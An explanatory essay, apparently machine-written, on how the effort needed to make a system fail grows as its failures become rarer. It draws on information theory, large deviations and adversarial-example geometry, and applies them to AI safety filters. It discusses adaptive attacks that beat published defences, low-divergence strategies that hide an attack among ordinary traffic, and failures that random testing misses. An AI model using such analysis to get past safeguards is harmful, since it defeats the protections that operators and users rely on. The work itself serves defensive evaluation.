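# How attacker effort grows as a system's failures are made rarer

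## Random failures, deliberate failures and the meaning of effort

Reliability engineers measure how often a system fails, while security engineers ask how much effort someone would need to make it fail on purpose. A defence can make a failure very rare in ordinary use and still leave it easy to find for anyone who looks for it. Researchers in cryptography and reliability theory have long studied how the effort an attacker needs changes as failures become rarer. The question now also matters to companies that run AI models, because a safeguard that almost never fails among ordinary users may also face people who do nothing but look for its failures.

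### Murphy's computer and Satan's

In a random environment, the inputs come from nature or from people with no interest in making the system fail. Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply to any ordinary message. Someone who sends it twenty messages a day would wait about 137 years, on average, to see one, and most people would tolerate that. In an adversarial environment, someone deliberately searches for a message that triggers a harmful reply. They need to find it only once, and can then send it every day or pass it on.

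Anderson and Needham named the two situations in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995). A programmer who has to cope with ordinary faults and mistakes is programming Murphy's computer, after Murphy's law. A programmer whose messages cross a network under an enemy's control is programming Satan's computer, which gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment. In his foreword to Anderson's *Security Engineering*, the security writer Schneier adds that the enemy does this "again and again", whereas a random fault occurs and passes.

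One of Anderson and Needham's cases shows that a failure can be very rare in normal use and still be easy to cause deliberately. A large British bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the magnetic strip of the card, so that cash machines could check it while the mainframe was busy overnight. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. Honest customers do not rewrite their cards, so they never triggered the flaw. But a thief with a card-encoding machine could put a stranger's account number on his own card and withdraw the stranger's money with his own PIN. He taught the trick to others, and the bank eventually had to move to fully online processing. Twenty years before Anderson and Needham described the case, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* had explained why flaws of this kind survive. Normal use rarely includes attempts at improper access,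 so nobody notices that such an attempt would work.

### A filter and its failures

Suppose the company behind the chatbot adds a second program, a filter that checks every exchange and blocks harmful replies. The filter fails when a harmful reply gets through. The first version fails on 1 ordinary message in 1,000, the second on 1 in a million, and the third on 1 in a billion.

The *benign distribution* is the distribution of inputs a system meets when nobody is trying to make it fail. For the filter, it is the usual mix of homework questions, recipes and broken spreadsheets. The *failure set* contains all the inputs on which the system fails in the way that matters. For the filter, these are the messages that would get a harmful reply past it. (If the chatbot's replies vary from one run to the next, the set contains runs, not messages.) The *failure rate*, p, is the probability of the failure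 set under the benign distribution. A thousand failures in a billion ordinary messages would give p = 1 in a million.

Reliability engineers had these ideas first, under other names. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) described a fault as a subset of the space of possible inputs, and called the probability distribution over that space the operational profile. They also saw that the analogy with security is limited, because an attacker never leaves the profile fixed. Attackers drop a line of attack that has failed, learn the system's peculiarities, and invent inputs that neither they nor the owner had imagined at the start. Some of those inputs may have had zero probability under the benign distribution, in which case p does not count them. The third filter's figure of one in a billion therefore depends on its ordinary users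 as well as on the filter, and may not hold for different users.

How the company got from the first version to the third also matters. It could have collected the failures that ordinary users ran into and retrained the filter on those. Or it could have used *adversarial training*, which trains a model on inputs found by attacking it. Testers would look for messages that beat the filter, label them correctly and add them to the training data. Both methods can lower p, but only adversarial training targets the failures an attacker would look for. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that a model trained this way usually loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs.

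### Rarity measured as surprise

The *surprise* of an event is minus the logarithm of its probability. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2. Getting twenty heads in a row from a fair coin has a surprise of twenty bits and a probability of about one in a million.

| Failure rate of the filter | Surprise in nats | Surprise in bits | Failures at 10 million ordinary messages a day |
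|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | about 10 | 10,000 a day |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | about 20 | 10 a day |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | about 30 | 1 every 100 days |

Each thousandfold cut in the failure rate adds the same 6.9 nats.

Surprise belongs to a single event. To compare two whole distributions one needs the *KL divergence*, the average extra surprise, under one distribution, of data that come from another. If the data follow Q and the observer expected P, it is

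D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x)/P(x)],

with the sum running over every possible outcome x. Someone who believes a coin is fair, when in fact it lands heads nine times in ten, suffers about 0.37 nats of extra surprise per toss. With P as the benign distribution and Q as the messages an attacker sends, the same formula measures how far the attack departs from ordinary traffic.

### What an attacker can see

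A *query* is one input sent to the system and its reply, such as one message to the chatbot and whatever comes back through the filter. An attacker with *black-box access* sees only the replies, as any customer would. An attacker with *white-box access* can examine the model's internals, as anyone can after downloading a model that its developer has published. NIST also recognises gray-box attackers, who might know a model's design but not its parameters. White-box access is a strong assumption, and researchers study it mainly to learn how a defence would perform in the worst case.

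An *adaptive attacker* chooses each attempt based on earlier replies. If one wording comes closer than another to passing the filter, the attacker starts the next attempt from it. The literature also uses "adaptive" for attacks designed against a particular defence. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues (2025) in which such attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against 12 recent defences whose failure rates were reported as near zero in the original tests.

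Each of those percentages is an *attack success rate*, the share of targets on which an attack succeeds within a stated budget. If testers try 200 harmful requests, with up to ten queries for each, and get 50 past the filter, the rate is 25%. This rate differs from p, which applies to messages that nobody chose in order to cause harm.

### The work factor

Security engineers measure a defence by its *work factor*, the work needed to break it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to analysts of physical security. It is still used in the market for safes, where Underwriters Laboratory sets how long a safe must withstand a burglary attempt, according to Bellevue University.

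Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. An intruder who types each one at a terminal, at ten seconds a try, needs 53 days to go through them all, so a four-letter password might be enough. A computer that tries a million a second finishes in under half a second. The same number of attempts takes about one ten-millionth of the time.

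An earlier measure of attacker effort comes from Shannon's 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, which defined a cipher's "work characteristic" as the average work, measured for example in man-hours, needed to find the key from a given amount of intercepted text. Shannon required the designer to maximise the *minimum* work over every possible method of attack, which is very hard because it includes methods nobody has thought of. Trying attacks therefore gives only an upper bound on that minimum, equal to the work required by the easiest attack found so far.

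Saltzer and Schroeder themselves had doubts about applying the idea to computers. Many protection mechanisms have no list of possibilities for an intruder to work through. The intruder has to wait for a hardware fault or search for a programmer's mistake, and nobody can reliably estimate how long either will take. The same is true of the filter, because nobody has a catalogue of its candidate failures. Even in cryptography, where the calculation works best, *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for comparing the costs of attacks, objects that the usual estimates are single numbers based on cost models that their users state only in part or not at all.

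### Units of effort

*Attacker effort* is what an attacker must spend to cause the failure. Littlewood and colleagues introduced effort because time, the natural variable in reliability, does not work for deliberate breaches. A system that nobody attacks may run for ever without a breach, so its hours of service are weak evidence of its strength. They counted money, elapsed time and the attacker's experience and ability as effort, including work done away from the target, such as practising on another system. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* has a longer list that includes education, processor time, on-line time and man-hours.

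A bundle like that is realistic but hard to plot against anything. Counting one thing at a time is more tractable, and for the filter the candidates are:

- information, in nats or bits: how much it takes to single out a message that fails
- size of change: how much of a harmless message the attacker must alter
- length: how many words the message must contain
- attempts: how many queries the attacker sends
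- computation: how many arithmetic operations the attacker's machines carry out
- expert time: how many hours a skilled person works on the problem

Several kinds of effort can be measured together in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure and finds that the cost of breaking safeguards varies more than a hundredfold across leading AI models.

The units of effort can scale differently for the same failure, and Shannon's arithmetic explains why. A simple substitution cipher, in which each letter stands for another, has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, so the key holds about 88 bits. A machine that tests one key every microsecond would need trillions of years to find it. If each test instead showed which half of the remaining keys contained the right one, about 88 tests would be enough. The attacker has to acquire 88 bits either way, but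 a test that halves the keys yields a whole bit, while a test of a single key yields about 10⁻²⁵ of a bit.

The same calculation applies to the third filter, whose failures have a surprise of 30 bits. An attacker who draws ordinary messages at random, and learns from each reply only whether the filter failed, gains about 3 × 10⁻⁸ bits per query and so needs about a billion queries. If every reply ruled out half of the remaining candidates, thirty queries would be enough. The attacker needs 30 bits of information in both cases, but random sampling takes more than thirty million times as many queries. Real systems presumably fall somewhere in between, depending on how much information their replies contain.

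Pliam (1998) pointed out that entropy, the average surprise of a random quantity, measured in bits, is a poor guide to how much work it takes to guess that quantity. For example, a secret might have one particular value half the time and otherwise be equally likely to be any of 2⁸⁰ others. Its entropy is 41 bits, which suggests a search through about two trillion possibilities, but an attacker who knows the odds has a 50% chance of guessing it on the first try.

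Ehghaghi and colleagues compare a model that complies with a harmful request on the first attempt with one that complies only on the tenth. With a budget of ten queries, both show an attack success rate of 100%. Queries also differ in how much computation they require. One attack in the study runs the target model more than a hundred times to choose each new attempt, while another runs it once. The researchers therefore count floating-point operations, the elementary steps of a computer's arithmetic.

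The expert time needed to find an attack can be out of proportion to the other effort the attack requires. In 1978 Needham and Schroeder published a procedure by which two computers could establish each other's identity over a network. Nobody reported for seventeen years that a third party could sit in the middle and impersonate one of them, although the attack takes only six messages.

### The question

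Littlewood and colleagues write E for the effort an attacker needs to break a system, in some chosen unit, and R(e) = P(E > e) for the probability that the system is still unbroken after the attacker has spent effort e. If inputs arrived at random, each with the same chance p of causing a failure, the average number needed would be 1/p. An attacker's chance of success need not stay constant. Attackers try their best ideas first, so the chance should fall as failed attempts pile up, but they also learn from those failures, which should raise it. Littlewood and colleagues did not know which effect is stronger, and they left open whether R(e) goes to zero, meaning that unlimited effort guarantees a breach.

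The question is then how E (its median, for example) grows as p falls, for each unit used to measure effort. From the first filter to the third, p falls by a factor of a million. If effort is proportional to 1/p, it rises by the same factor. If it is proportional to the surprise, it only triples, from 6.9 to 20.7. An argument that difficulty grows in this second way comes from large-deviation theory, the mathematics of very rare events. Effort might not grow at all if attackers never relied on the failures the company removed.

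The effort an attacker needs depends on the failure rate, what the attacker knows about the failure set, which inputs they can send, and how much the replies reveal. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the entire system except the key, and called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe". An estimate of effort that assumes black-box access is less safe in this sense, because it holds only while the filter's internals stay secret.

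## Surprise: why an exponentially rarer failure may be only linearly harder to cause

The idea that an exponentially rarer failure is only linearly harder to cause comes from Jan Kirchner, an AI safety researcher, who set it out in *adversarial attacks and optimal control*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety. The argument goes like this:

1. A catastrophe happens only if enough of n independent trials go wrong.
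2. Its probability then falls exponentially as n grows, roughly as exp(−nI). Mathematicians call I the *rate function*.
3. To find I, solve a control problem: out of all the ways the catastrophe could happen, look for the least surprising, and work out its surprise per trial.
4. The total surprise is therefore about nI, which grows in proportion to n.
5. Anyone who wants to cause the catastrophe has to bring about that much surprise, so the difficulty of an attack also grows in proportion to n.

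The mathematics up to the total surprise is standard. Equating surprise with difficulty is an interpretation, and Kirchner put "difficulty" in quotation marks.

### House deals and coin flips

Kirchner's example was Zillow, an American property website that began buying, renovating and reselling houses. Zillow paid too much, lost $420 million and laid off many of its staff. Following a Twitter thread, Kirchner suggested that the company had mistaken an adversarial environment for a random one by relying on automatic price estimates that looked good on average. Owners and agents knew more about each house than Zillow did, and could sell it the ones it overvalued.

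A commenter on the post disputed this, citing anonymous posts and insiders who talked to Bloomberg. By their account, Zillow had two sets of price models and knew that buying at the higher prices would lead to the winner's curse, in which a buyer mostly wins the houses it has overbid for. Managers bought at those prices anyway to meet growth targets. The commenter pointed out that competitors with similar models and data had done much better. Kirchner added a note to the post and agreed that the story was a poor example of mistaking an adversarial environment for a random one.

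The calculation doesn't depend on what happened at Zillow. Suppose that each deal loses money with probability 0.4, independently of the others, and that a company goes bankrupt if at least 60% of its n deals lose money. Any particular sequence of deals in which a fraction s lose money has probability 0.4^(sn) × 0.6^((1−s)n). The number of such sequences is n!/[(sn)! ((1−s)n)!], which for large n is about exp(n h(s)), where

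h(s) = −s ln s − (1−s) ln(1−s).

Multiplying the probability of one sequence by the number of sequences gives

P(s) ≈ exp(−n I(s)), with I(s) = s ln(s/0.4) + (1−s) ln((1−s)/0.6).

I(s) is the KL divergence of a coin that loses with probability s from a coin that loses with probability 0.4. For s = 0.6, it is 0.081 nats per deal. *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (Burenev, Cloete et al., 2025) derives the general formula in the same way.

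With 100 deals, the approximation nI gives a surprise of 8.1 nats for bankruptcy. This is still rough, since the exact surprise is 10.1 nats, a probability of about 4 in 100,000. With 1,000 deals, nI is 81 nats and the exact surprise is 84. Increasing the number of deals tenfold raises the exact surprise about eightfold, while the probability falls by a factor of more than 10³¹.

Kirchner gets the same formula by supposing that someone causes the bankruptcy deliberately. This person can choose any sequence of deals in which 60% lose money, and tries to make its *excess surprise* as small as possible. The excess surprise is the average surprise per deal for someone who expects 40% of deals to lose money, minus the average for someone who expects 60%. The subtraction is needed because every particular sequence of 100 deals is very improbable, even an ordinary one. It corrects for the huge number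 of sequences that would bankrupt the company equally well.

In this example, the only thing to optimise is how many deals lose money, because their order makes no difference. The log-probability of 60% losses falls by 0.081 nats per deal, and that of 70% losses falls by 0.184. A rare event usually happens in the least improbable way, so a company that goes bankrupt after a long run of deals will almost always have lost money on close to 60% of them. As Burenev and colleagues explain, the company's deals look much like flips of a coin that loses 60% of the time.

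All this depends on the deals being independent. Suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance of a housing crash in which every deal loses money. However many houses the company buys, its chance of bankruptcy never drops below 1 in 1,000, and the surprise never rises above 6.9 nats. Burenev and colleagues discuss a mathematical case of this kind, in which one shared coin flip is added to an average and the result never settles to a single value. A filter's mistakes on different messages presumably share causes too, since they all come from the same training.

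### From averages to control theory

Harald Cramér, a Swedish statistician studying how insurance claims were distributed, proved the general theorem for averages of independent quantities in 1938. For an average of n independent copies of a quantity X, the rate function is the largest value of ks − ln E[exp(kX)] over all k. For coin flips this reduces to the formula above. The theorem requires E[exp(kX)] to be finite, which is not true of every distribution. The Cauchy distribution, for example, produces extreme values so often that the average of a thousand draws is as erratic as a single draw.

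Sanov's theorem extends the result from averages to whole distributions. If ordinary messages follow P, the chance that n of them show the frequencies Q is about exp(−n D(Q‖P)). The KL divergence D(Q‖P) is therefore a rate function that measures how unlikely it is, per message, for ordinary traffic to look like an attacker's by accident. According to Burenev and colleagues, Boltzmann did the same calculation for the energies of gas particles 80 years before Sanov.

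In the work of Freidlin and Wentzell the rare event is a path, and the control problem becomes a literal one. Touchette (2011), in *A basic introduction to large deviations*, describes a particle that moves under a force f and weak random noise of variance ε. The probability that it follows a given path x(t) is about exp(−I[x]/ε), where

I[x] = ½ ∫ (ẋ − f(x))² dt.

(Touchette leaves out the usual factor of ½.) The term in brackets is the difference between how the particle moves and how it would move without noise. It is also the push needed to steer the particle along the path deliberately. So when noise carries the particle somewhere unusual, the most likely path is the one that would take the least total squared push. Scientists use this in reverse to estimate the probabilities of extreme events. *Extreme Event Quantification in Dynamical Systems with Random Components* (Dematteis, Grafke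 and Vanden-Eijnden, 2018) combines large deviations with optimal control to estimate how likely some quantity is to pass a high threshold.

Boué and Dupuis found a formula that is exact at any level of noise. It concerns Brownian motion, the path W of a particle that only noise moves. Budhiraja (2024), in *On Some Extensions of the Boué-Dupuis Variational Formula*, states it for any bounded function F of the path:

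−ln E[exp(−F(W))] = inf over v of E[½ ∫ |v|² dt + F(W + ∫ v dt)].

Here v is a push that can depend on the particle's path so far but not on future noise. Let F be a penalty that is zero if the path ends in failure and very large otherwise. As the penalty grows, the left-hand side approaches ln(1/p), the surprise of the failure, and the right-hand side approaches the smallest average effort needed to push the particle into failure. These two quantities are therefore equal.

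The equality holds because every distribution of paths at a finite KL divergence from Brownian motion is, intuitively, Brownian motion with some push added (*An Lᵖ-Variational Formula on Wiener Space*, 2026). Lehec (2010), in *Representation formula for the entropy and functional inequalities*, proves that the least effort needed to produce such a distribution equals its KL divergence from Brownian motion, where effort is again half the average total squared push. The distribution containing only paths that end in failure, in their natural proportions, has a divergence of ln(1/p). Kirchner's link between surprise and control is therefore a theorem for Brownian motion, provided that an attacker's effort is measured by squared push relative to the noise.

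### A bound for a single message

A message to a chatbot is not Brownian motion, and it is not a long run of independent trials either. A simpler result covers it. Let P be the benign distribution, E the failure set and p the probability of E under P. An attacker sends messages from another distribution Q, at a KL divergence D from P. The attacker's chance of causing the failure is then

Q(E) ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

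Bassily, Moran and colleagues proved this in *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017), while studying learning algorithms that retain little information about their training data. Their version is in bits, with 1 in place of ln 2.

To prove it, write q for Q(E) and sort all possible messages into failing ones and safe ones. The divergence then splits into three parts:

D = d(q‖p) + q × (divergence among failing messages) + (1−q) × (divergence among safe messages),

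where d(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)) compares only the chances of failing. A KL divergence is never negative, so D is at least d(q‖p). Multiplying out gives

d(q‖p) = q ln(1/p) + (1−q) ln(1/(1−p)) − h(q).

The middle term is never negative, and the function h(q) from the house deals is at most ln 2, so D ≥ q ln(1/p) − ln 2. Rearranging this gives the bound.

The same split gives the smallest D that makes failure certain. If q = 1, then D equals ln(1/p) plus the divergence among failing messages. The attacker can reduce that second term to zero by sending failing messages in the same proportions as ordinary users do, which is what conditioning on failure means. Each failing message then becomes 1/p times as likely as before, so each contributes the same ln(1/p) nats to the average.

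Against the filter with a failure rate of one in a million, an attacker needs 13.8 nats to be certain of success and about 6.2 for an even chance. The simple bound is close to exact at an even chance, where h(q) equals ln 2, but poor at small divergences. At D = 0 the attacker is just an ordinary user, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and the bound still allows 5%. Issa, Esposito and Gastpar (2019), in *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error*, avoid this by solving d(q‖p) = D for q directly. They show that no better bound is possible from p and D alone. It gives these minimum divergences, in nats:

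| Failure rate | For a 1% chance | For an even chance | For certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.082 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 | 9.7 | 20.7 |

Each time the failure rate falls a thousandfold, an attacker needs about 3.5 more nats for an even chance of causing a failure, half the increase needed for certainty. This is Kirchner's linear growth, without assuming independent trials.

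The 1% column is less reassuring for the defender. Someone who sends one failing message in every 100, and ordinary messages otherwise, has a D of less than 0.1 nats from the traffic of the one-in-a-million filter, but causes the failure 10,000 times as often as an ordinary user. Because D is an average, an attacker can keep it low by behaving normally most of the time, which may be enough for someone who only needs to succeed once.

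The bound is no help when p is zero. Causing the failure then requires an infinite divergence, but an attacker reaches that by sending even one kind of input that ordinary users never send. The card fraud at the British bank, for example, required an infinite divergence, but in practice it took a card-encoding machine.

### What a nat costs

Kirchner applied the conversion to a filter built by Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. The filter's failure rate had fallen from 2.5% to 0.002%, which raised the surprise of a failure from about 3.6 nats to 10.8. Whether that made the filter three times as hard to beat depends on what an attacker has to do to gain each nat.

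If someone monitoring the traffic knows both distributions, each message gives them, on average, D nats of evidence that the sender is not an ordinary user. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to limit the total evidence across messages.

Without a monitor, moving many nats from the benign distribution can take almost no effort. Suppose someone always asks the chatbot for the same pancake recipe in the same words, and ordinary users send those words once in a billion messages. Without any skill or effort, this person has moved 20.7 nats from the benign distribution, which is as far as an attacker has to go to be certain of beating the one-in-a-billion filter. Someone who copies a working attack from a website also gets all the nats they need in a few seconds, because another person has already done the searching.

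The particle is another case where failure becomes more surprising without becoming harder to cause. Suppose that it starts at 0, that no force acts on it, and that failure means being beyond 1 after one second. If the noise has a variance of 0.04, this happens by chance about 3 times in 10 million. Halving the variance reduces that to about 8 times in 10 trillion, which nearly doubles the surprise. But a steady push of slightly more than 1 unit still gets the particle there most of the time, and does so more reliably when there is less noise. The formula of Boué and Dupuis gives the push a higher value only because it measures pushes relative to the noise. In ordinary units, the attacker has to push no harder than before.

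Nats can also take a lot of effort to gain. One example is an attacker who knows nothing about the filter and can only draw ordinary messages at random and keep the best. A commenter on Kirchner's post suggested that choosing the best of k samples supplies about ln k nats, and Kirchner agreed. ln k is the most it can supply. The attacker can end up with a particular message only if it is among the k draws, and the chance of that is at most k times the message's ordinary probability. No message becomes more than k times as likely, so the divergence cannot exceed ln k.

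Obtaining ln(1/p) nats in this way takes at least 1/p samples. Each further nat multiplies the number of samples by e, or about 2.7, so the attacker's effort again grows exponentially with the number of nats. For an even chance against the one-in-a-million filter, the attacker needs about 693,000 random messages.

Choosing the best of k random messages usually shifts the distribution by much less than ln k nats. For k = 500, ln k is 6.2, which is the shift needed for an even chance of beating the one-in-a-million filter. But 500 random messages include one that causes a failure only about once in 2,000 tries. If the attacker can tell only whether a message causes a failure, choosing the best of the 500 shifts the distribution by less than 0.003 nats, because all the other messages look equally good.

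Difficulty therefore grows linearly only if each additional nat of surprise takes about as much effort as the last, as it would for Shannon's cipher if every test ruled out half of the remaining keys. Kirchner's argument leaves out how much an attacker learns from each attempt. With some failures, such as those that depend on a secret trigger, the attacker may learn almost nothing until an attempt succeeds.

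A similar gap separates effort from *optimization power*, a measure that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2008. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of possible outcomes that an agent wants at least as much as the one it achieved. An agent that gets one of the best million outcomes out of a trillion has exerted about 20 bits.

Kirchner suspected a connection between optimization power and surprise but could not complete it. In a simple attack, the attacker wants the failure and is indifferent between all other outcomes. If outcomes are weighted by their probability under the benign distribution, the share as good as a failure is p, so the optimization power is log₂(1/p), which is the surprise in bits. With other weights, the two numbers can differ. Counting every possible message equally, for instance, gives a lot of weight to gibberish that nobody sends. With any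 weights, optimization power measures how small a target the agent hit, so a lucky guess scores as many bits as a month of planning that hits the same target.

### Limiting the attacker's channel

Kirchner also proposed using the argument for defence. The surprise of a catastrophe, log₂(1/p), is a lower bound on the information an attacker needs to cause it. If all of the attacker's influence had to pass through a single channel, a defender might restrict the channel until it carried too little information to cause the failure. For a failure with a probability of one in a million, the limit would be just under 20 bits.

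A channel of b bits lets the attacker choose one of 2^b messages. Suppose the defender draws these messages at random from ordinary traffic, where each fails with probability p. The chance that at least one of them fails is then at most 2^b × p. If p is one in a million, 10 bits give the attacker 1,024 messages and the chance is about 0.1%. With 20 bits the bound exceeds 1, and the true chance is about 65%. The proposal therefore works here as long as the defender keeps b well below log₂(1/p), and each bit below that roughly halves the risk. If the chatbot reads a whole conversation before it replies, b includes the bits of all the messages in it.

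Issa and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose each possible choice would cause the failure with probability at most p if the attacker made it blindly. Then an attacker who sees everything before choosing succeeds with probability at most p times the number of choices. Bassily and colleagues prove a version for attackers who make only partial use of what they see. If the choice and the menu share m bits of mutual information, the failure has probability at most (m + 1)/log₂(1/p). An attacker who chooses at random from the menu has m = 0, whatever the menu's size.

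Both results require that no choice is dangerous in itself, and real menus rarely meet that condition. For example, a program might have two buttons, one of which deletes all the company's records. Staff know what it does and press it once in a million sessions. A deletion therefore has a surprise of about 20 bits, but a user can cause one by sending the program a single bit. The number of bits needed to send a message depends on the design of the channel, while the message's surprise depends on how often ordinary users send it. The two agree for a random menu, but an attacker who can put a known failure on the menu, or who finds one there, does not need log₂(1/p) bits.

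Kirchner came close to this objection in reply to a comment, imagining an AI with a control panel for the entire universe and asking how many operations it would need to cause a catastrophe. Kirchner conceded that there was no obvious way to lay out the panel, but thought the answer was probably still more than one. However, one operation would be enough if the panel had a button for the catastrophe.

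An engineer could make the proposal work by tying the length of each message to its surprise. Compression software does something similar by giving a message x a code of about log₂(1/P(x)) bits, so rarer messages get longer codes. A single failing message cannot be more common than all failures together, so its code has at least log₂(1/p) bits, and a channel that carries fewer would block it. But the same channel would block every harmless message that makes up less than a millionth of the traffic, so a chatbot could receive only greetings, thanks and a few stock questions.

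## Size of change: how much of an input must be altered to reach a rare failure

Attackers are not always free to send whatever they like. Someone who wants a car to misread a road sign has to leave a sign that other drivers still recognise. For such attackers, effort is the size of the change: how far the nearest failing input lies from the ordinary input they start with. (Someone who can type anything into a chatbot has no such limit, and gains little from a failure being close to an ordinary message.)

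An image is a list of numbers, so researchers often measure changes to it by straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a series of separate steps, such as coin flips, they count the steps that differ. Under conditions that real systems only partly meet, the change an attacker needs, by either measure, grows with the square root of the surprise. This is slower than the linear growth in Kirchner's argument, so it is worse for the defender.

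### Distance to a flat boundary

Suppose the benign distribution consists of noisy copies of an image x₀, made by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the image's n numbers. A classifier, a program that names what an image shows, gets x₀ right but gets every image beyond a flat surface at distance d from x₀ wrong.

Only the part of the noise that points straight at the surface can carry the image across it. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however large n is. The failure rate is therefore p = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

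d = −σ Φ⁻¹(p).

For small p, this distance is roughly σ√(2 ln(1/p)), because Φ(−t) shrinks about as fast as exp(−t²/2). The exact distance is 3.1σ at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 (the rough formula gives 3.7σ), 4.8σ at 1 in a million (5.3σ) and 6.0σ at 1 in a billion (6.4σ).

So when the failure rate falls by a factor of a million, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion, the surprise triples and the distance does not quite double. To double the distance of a one-in-a-million failure, the defender would have to cut its rate to about 1 in 10²¹. This assumes that σ stays the same, because reducing the noise makes failures rarer without moving the surface, as with the particle in the previous section.

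*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs made of 3,072 numbers each. If a classifier with a flat boundary fails on 1% of noisy copies of an image when the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far, because noise added to n numbers has a length of about σ√n. Almost all of that length is in directions that don't affect the classifier's output, whereas an attacker who knows the right direction can make the whole change in that direction. Even at a failure rate of 1 in a billion, the nearest error would be 0.6 away, about a ninth of the length of typical noise.

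### Other shapes of failure set

The *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* limits how far a classifier's failures can be from a typical noisy image, whatever shape the failure set has. If the set has probability p under Gaussian noise, and p is less than one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the set is at most −σΦ⁻¹(p). Only a flat boundary reaches this maximum, so it is the worst case for an attacker who starts from a typical noisy image. A defender can increase the median distance beyond this maximum only by making the failures rarer, not by rearranging them.

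More generally, a noisy image has a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ) of being within a distance r of the failure set. Among sets with the same probability, those with a flat boundary have the least edge, so they grow most slowly as r increases. If p is one in a million, at least half of all noisy images are within 4.8σ of a failure, and all but 1 in 1,000 are within 7.8σ. In some high-dimensional spaces, any set that is not extremely improbable is close to almost every point, which mathematicians call *concentration of measure*.

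The inequality doesn't apply to the clean image at the centre. Suppose a classifier fails on the longest 1% of noise vectors. With 3,072 dimensions and σ = 0.1, the clean image is then about 5.7 from the nearest error instead of 0.23. But a typical noisy copy is only about 0.16 from an error, because noise vectors hardly vary in length.

### Predicted and measured distances

Ford and colleagues tested how well the flat-boundary formula describes neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error is 2.33σ from the image. They then searched for the nearest error with white-box access, and for most images the distance they found was close to this prediction. Because a search can miss the nearest error, the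 distances they found are upper bounds on the true distances.

In one case, an ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda image as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246 from the original image, and the search found one at 0.189. A typical noisy copy was 31.4 away. When any wrong label counted, the search found an error only 0.024 away, an image labelled as an indri, which is a kind of lemur. A prediction based on one common mistake can therefore greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

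An adversarially trained network deviated most from the formula. Its nearest errors were farther from clean images than the formula predicted from its failure rate in noise, as expected, since adversarial training targets nearby errors. For noisy images, the isoperimetric inequality limits how far away any classifier's nearest errors can be at a given failure rate, and all five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were close to this limit. On these images, adversarial training helped mainly by reducing errors in noise.

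Ford and colleagues found one exception, an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits whose boundary was not close to flat. It resisted small changes better but made no fewer errors in noise. Several published defences that later attacks had broken also made no difference to errors in noise, so they suggested using noise as a quick check on new defences. Testing with noise would be a poor substitute for attacking the defences. Adversarial training also cut accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from 85% to 55%, so a model can fail less often under one benign distribution and more often under another.

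### Errors that random testing misses

A failure rate of 1% is high for a chatbot's filter. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied much rarer failures in an artificial task known as "adversarial spheres". A network had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

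A white-box search still found errors. It looked only at points on the inner sphere, so every error was an input that could have come up in testing. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error it found was 0.18, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart.

On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about −Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the failure rate and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With 500 dimensions and a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, this is 0.23, not much more than the distance the search found. The average distance is largest when the errors form a cap around one pole. In high dimensions almost all of the sphere's area is near the equator, so even a cap with a tiny share of the area extends most of the way to the equator.

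Gilmer and colleagues studied a simpler network whose errors they could work out from its parameters. After training on a million points, it had an estimated failure rate of 10⁻²⁰, too low for any feasible amount of random testing to find a failure. Yet errors existed, because 325 of the 500 numbers that determined its boundary were wrong. By the formula, the average distance from an input to the nearest error would be at most 0.41, less than twice the distance at a failure rate of 1 in 10 million. With unlimited training data, the same network learned all 500 numbers correctly and had no errors, which in this task helped the defender far more than making errors rarer.

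*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to any concentrated space. One example is the space of strings of independent symbols, where the size of a change is the number of symbols altered. Like the isoperimetric inequality, the proof shows that a nearby failure exists but does not give the attacker a way to find it.

### Changing the steps of a process

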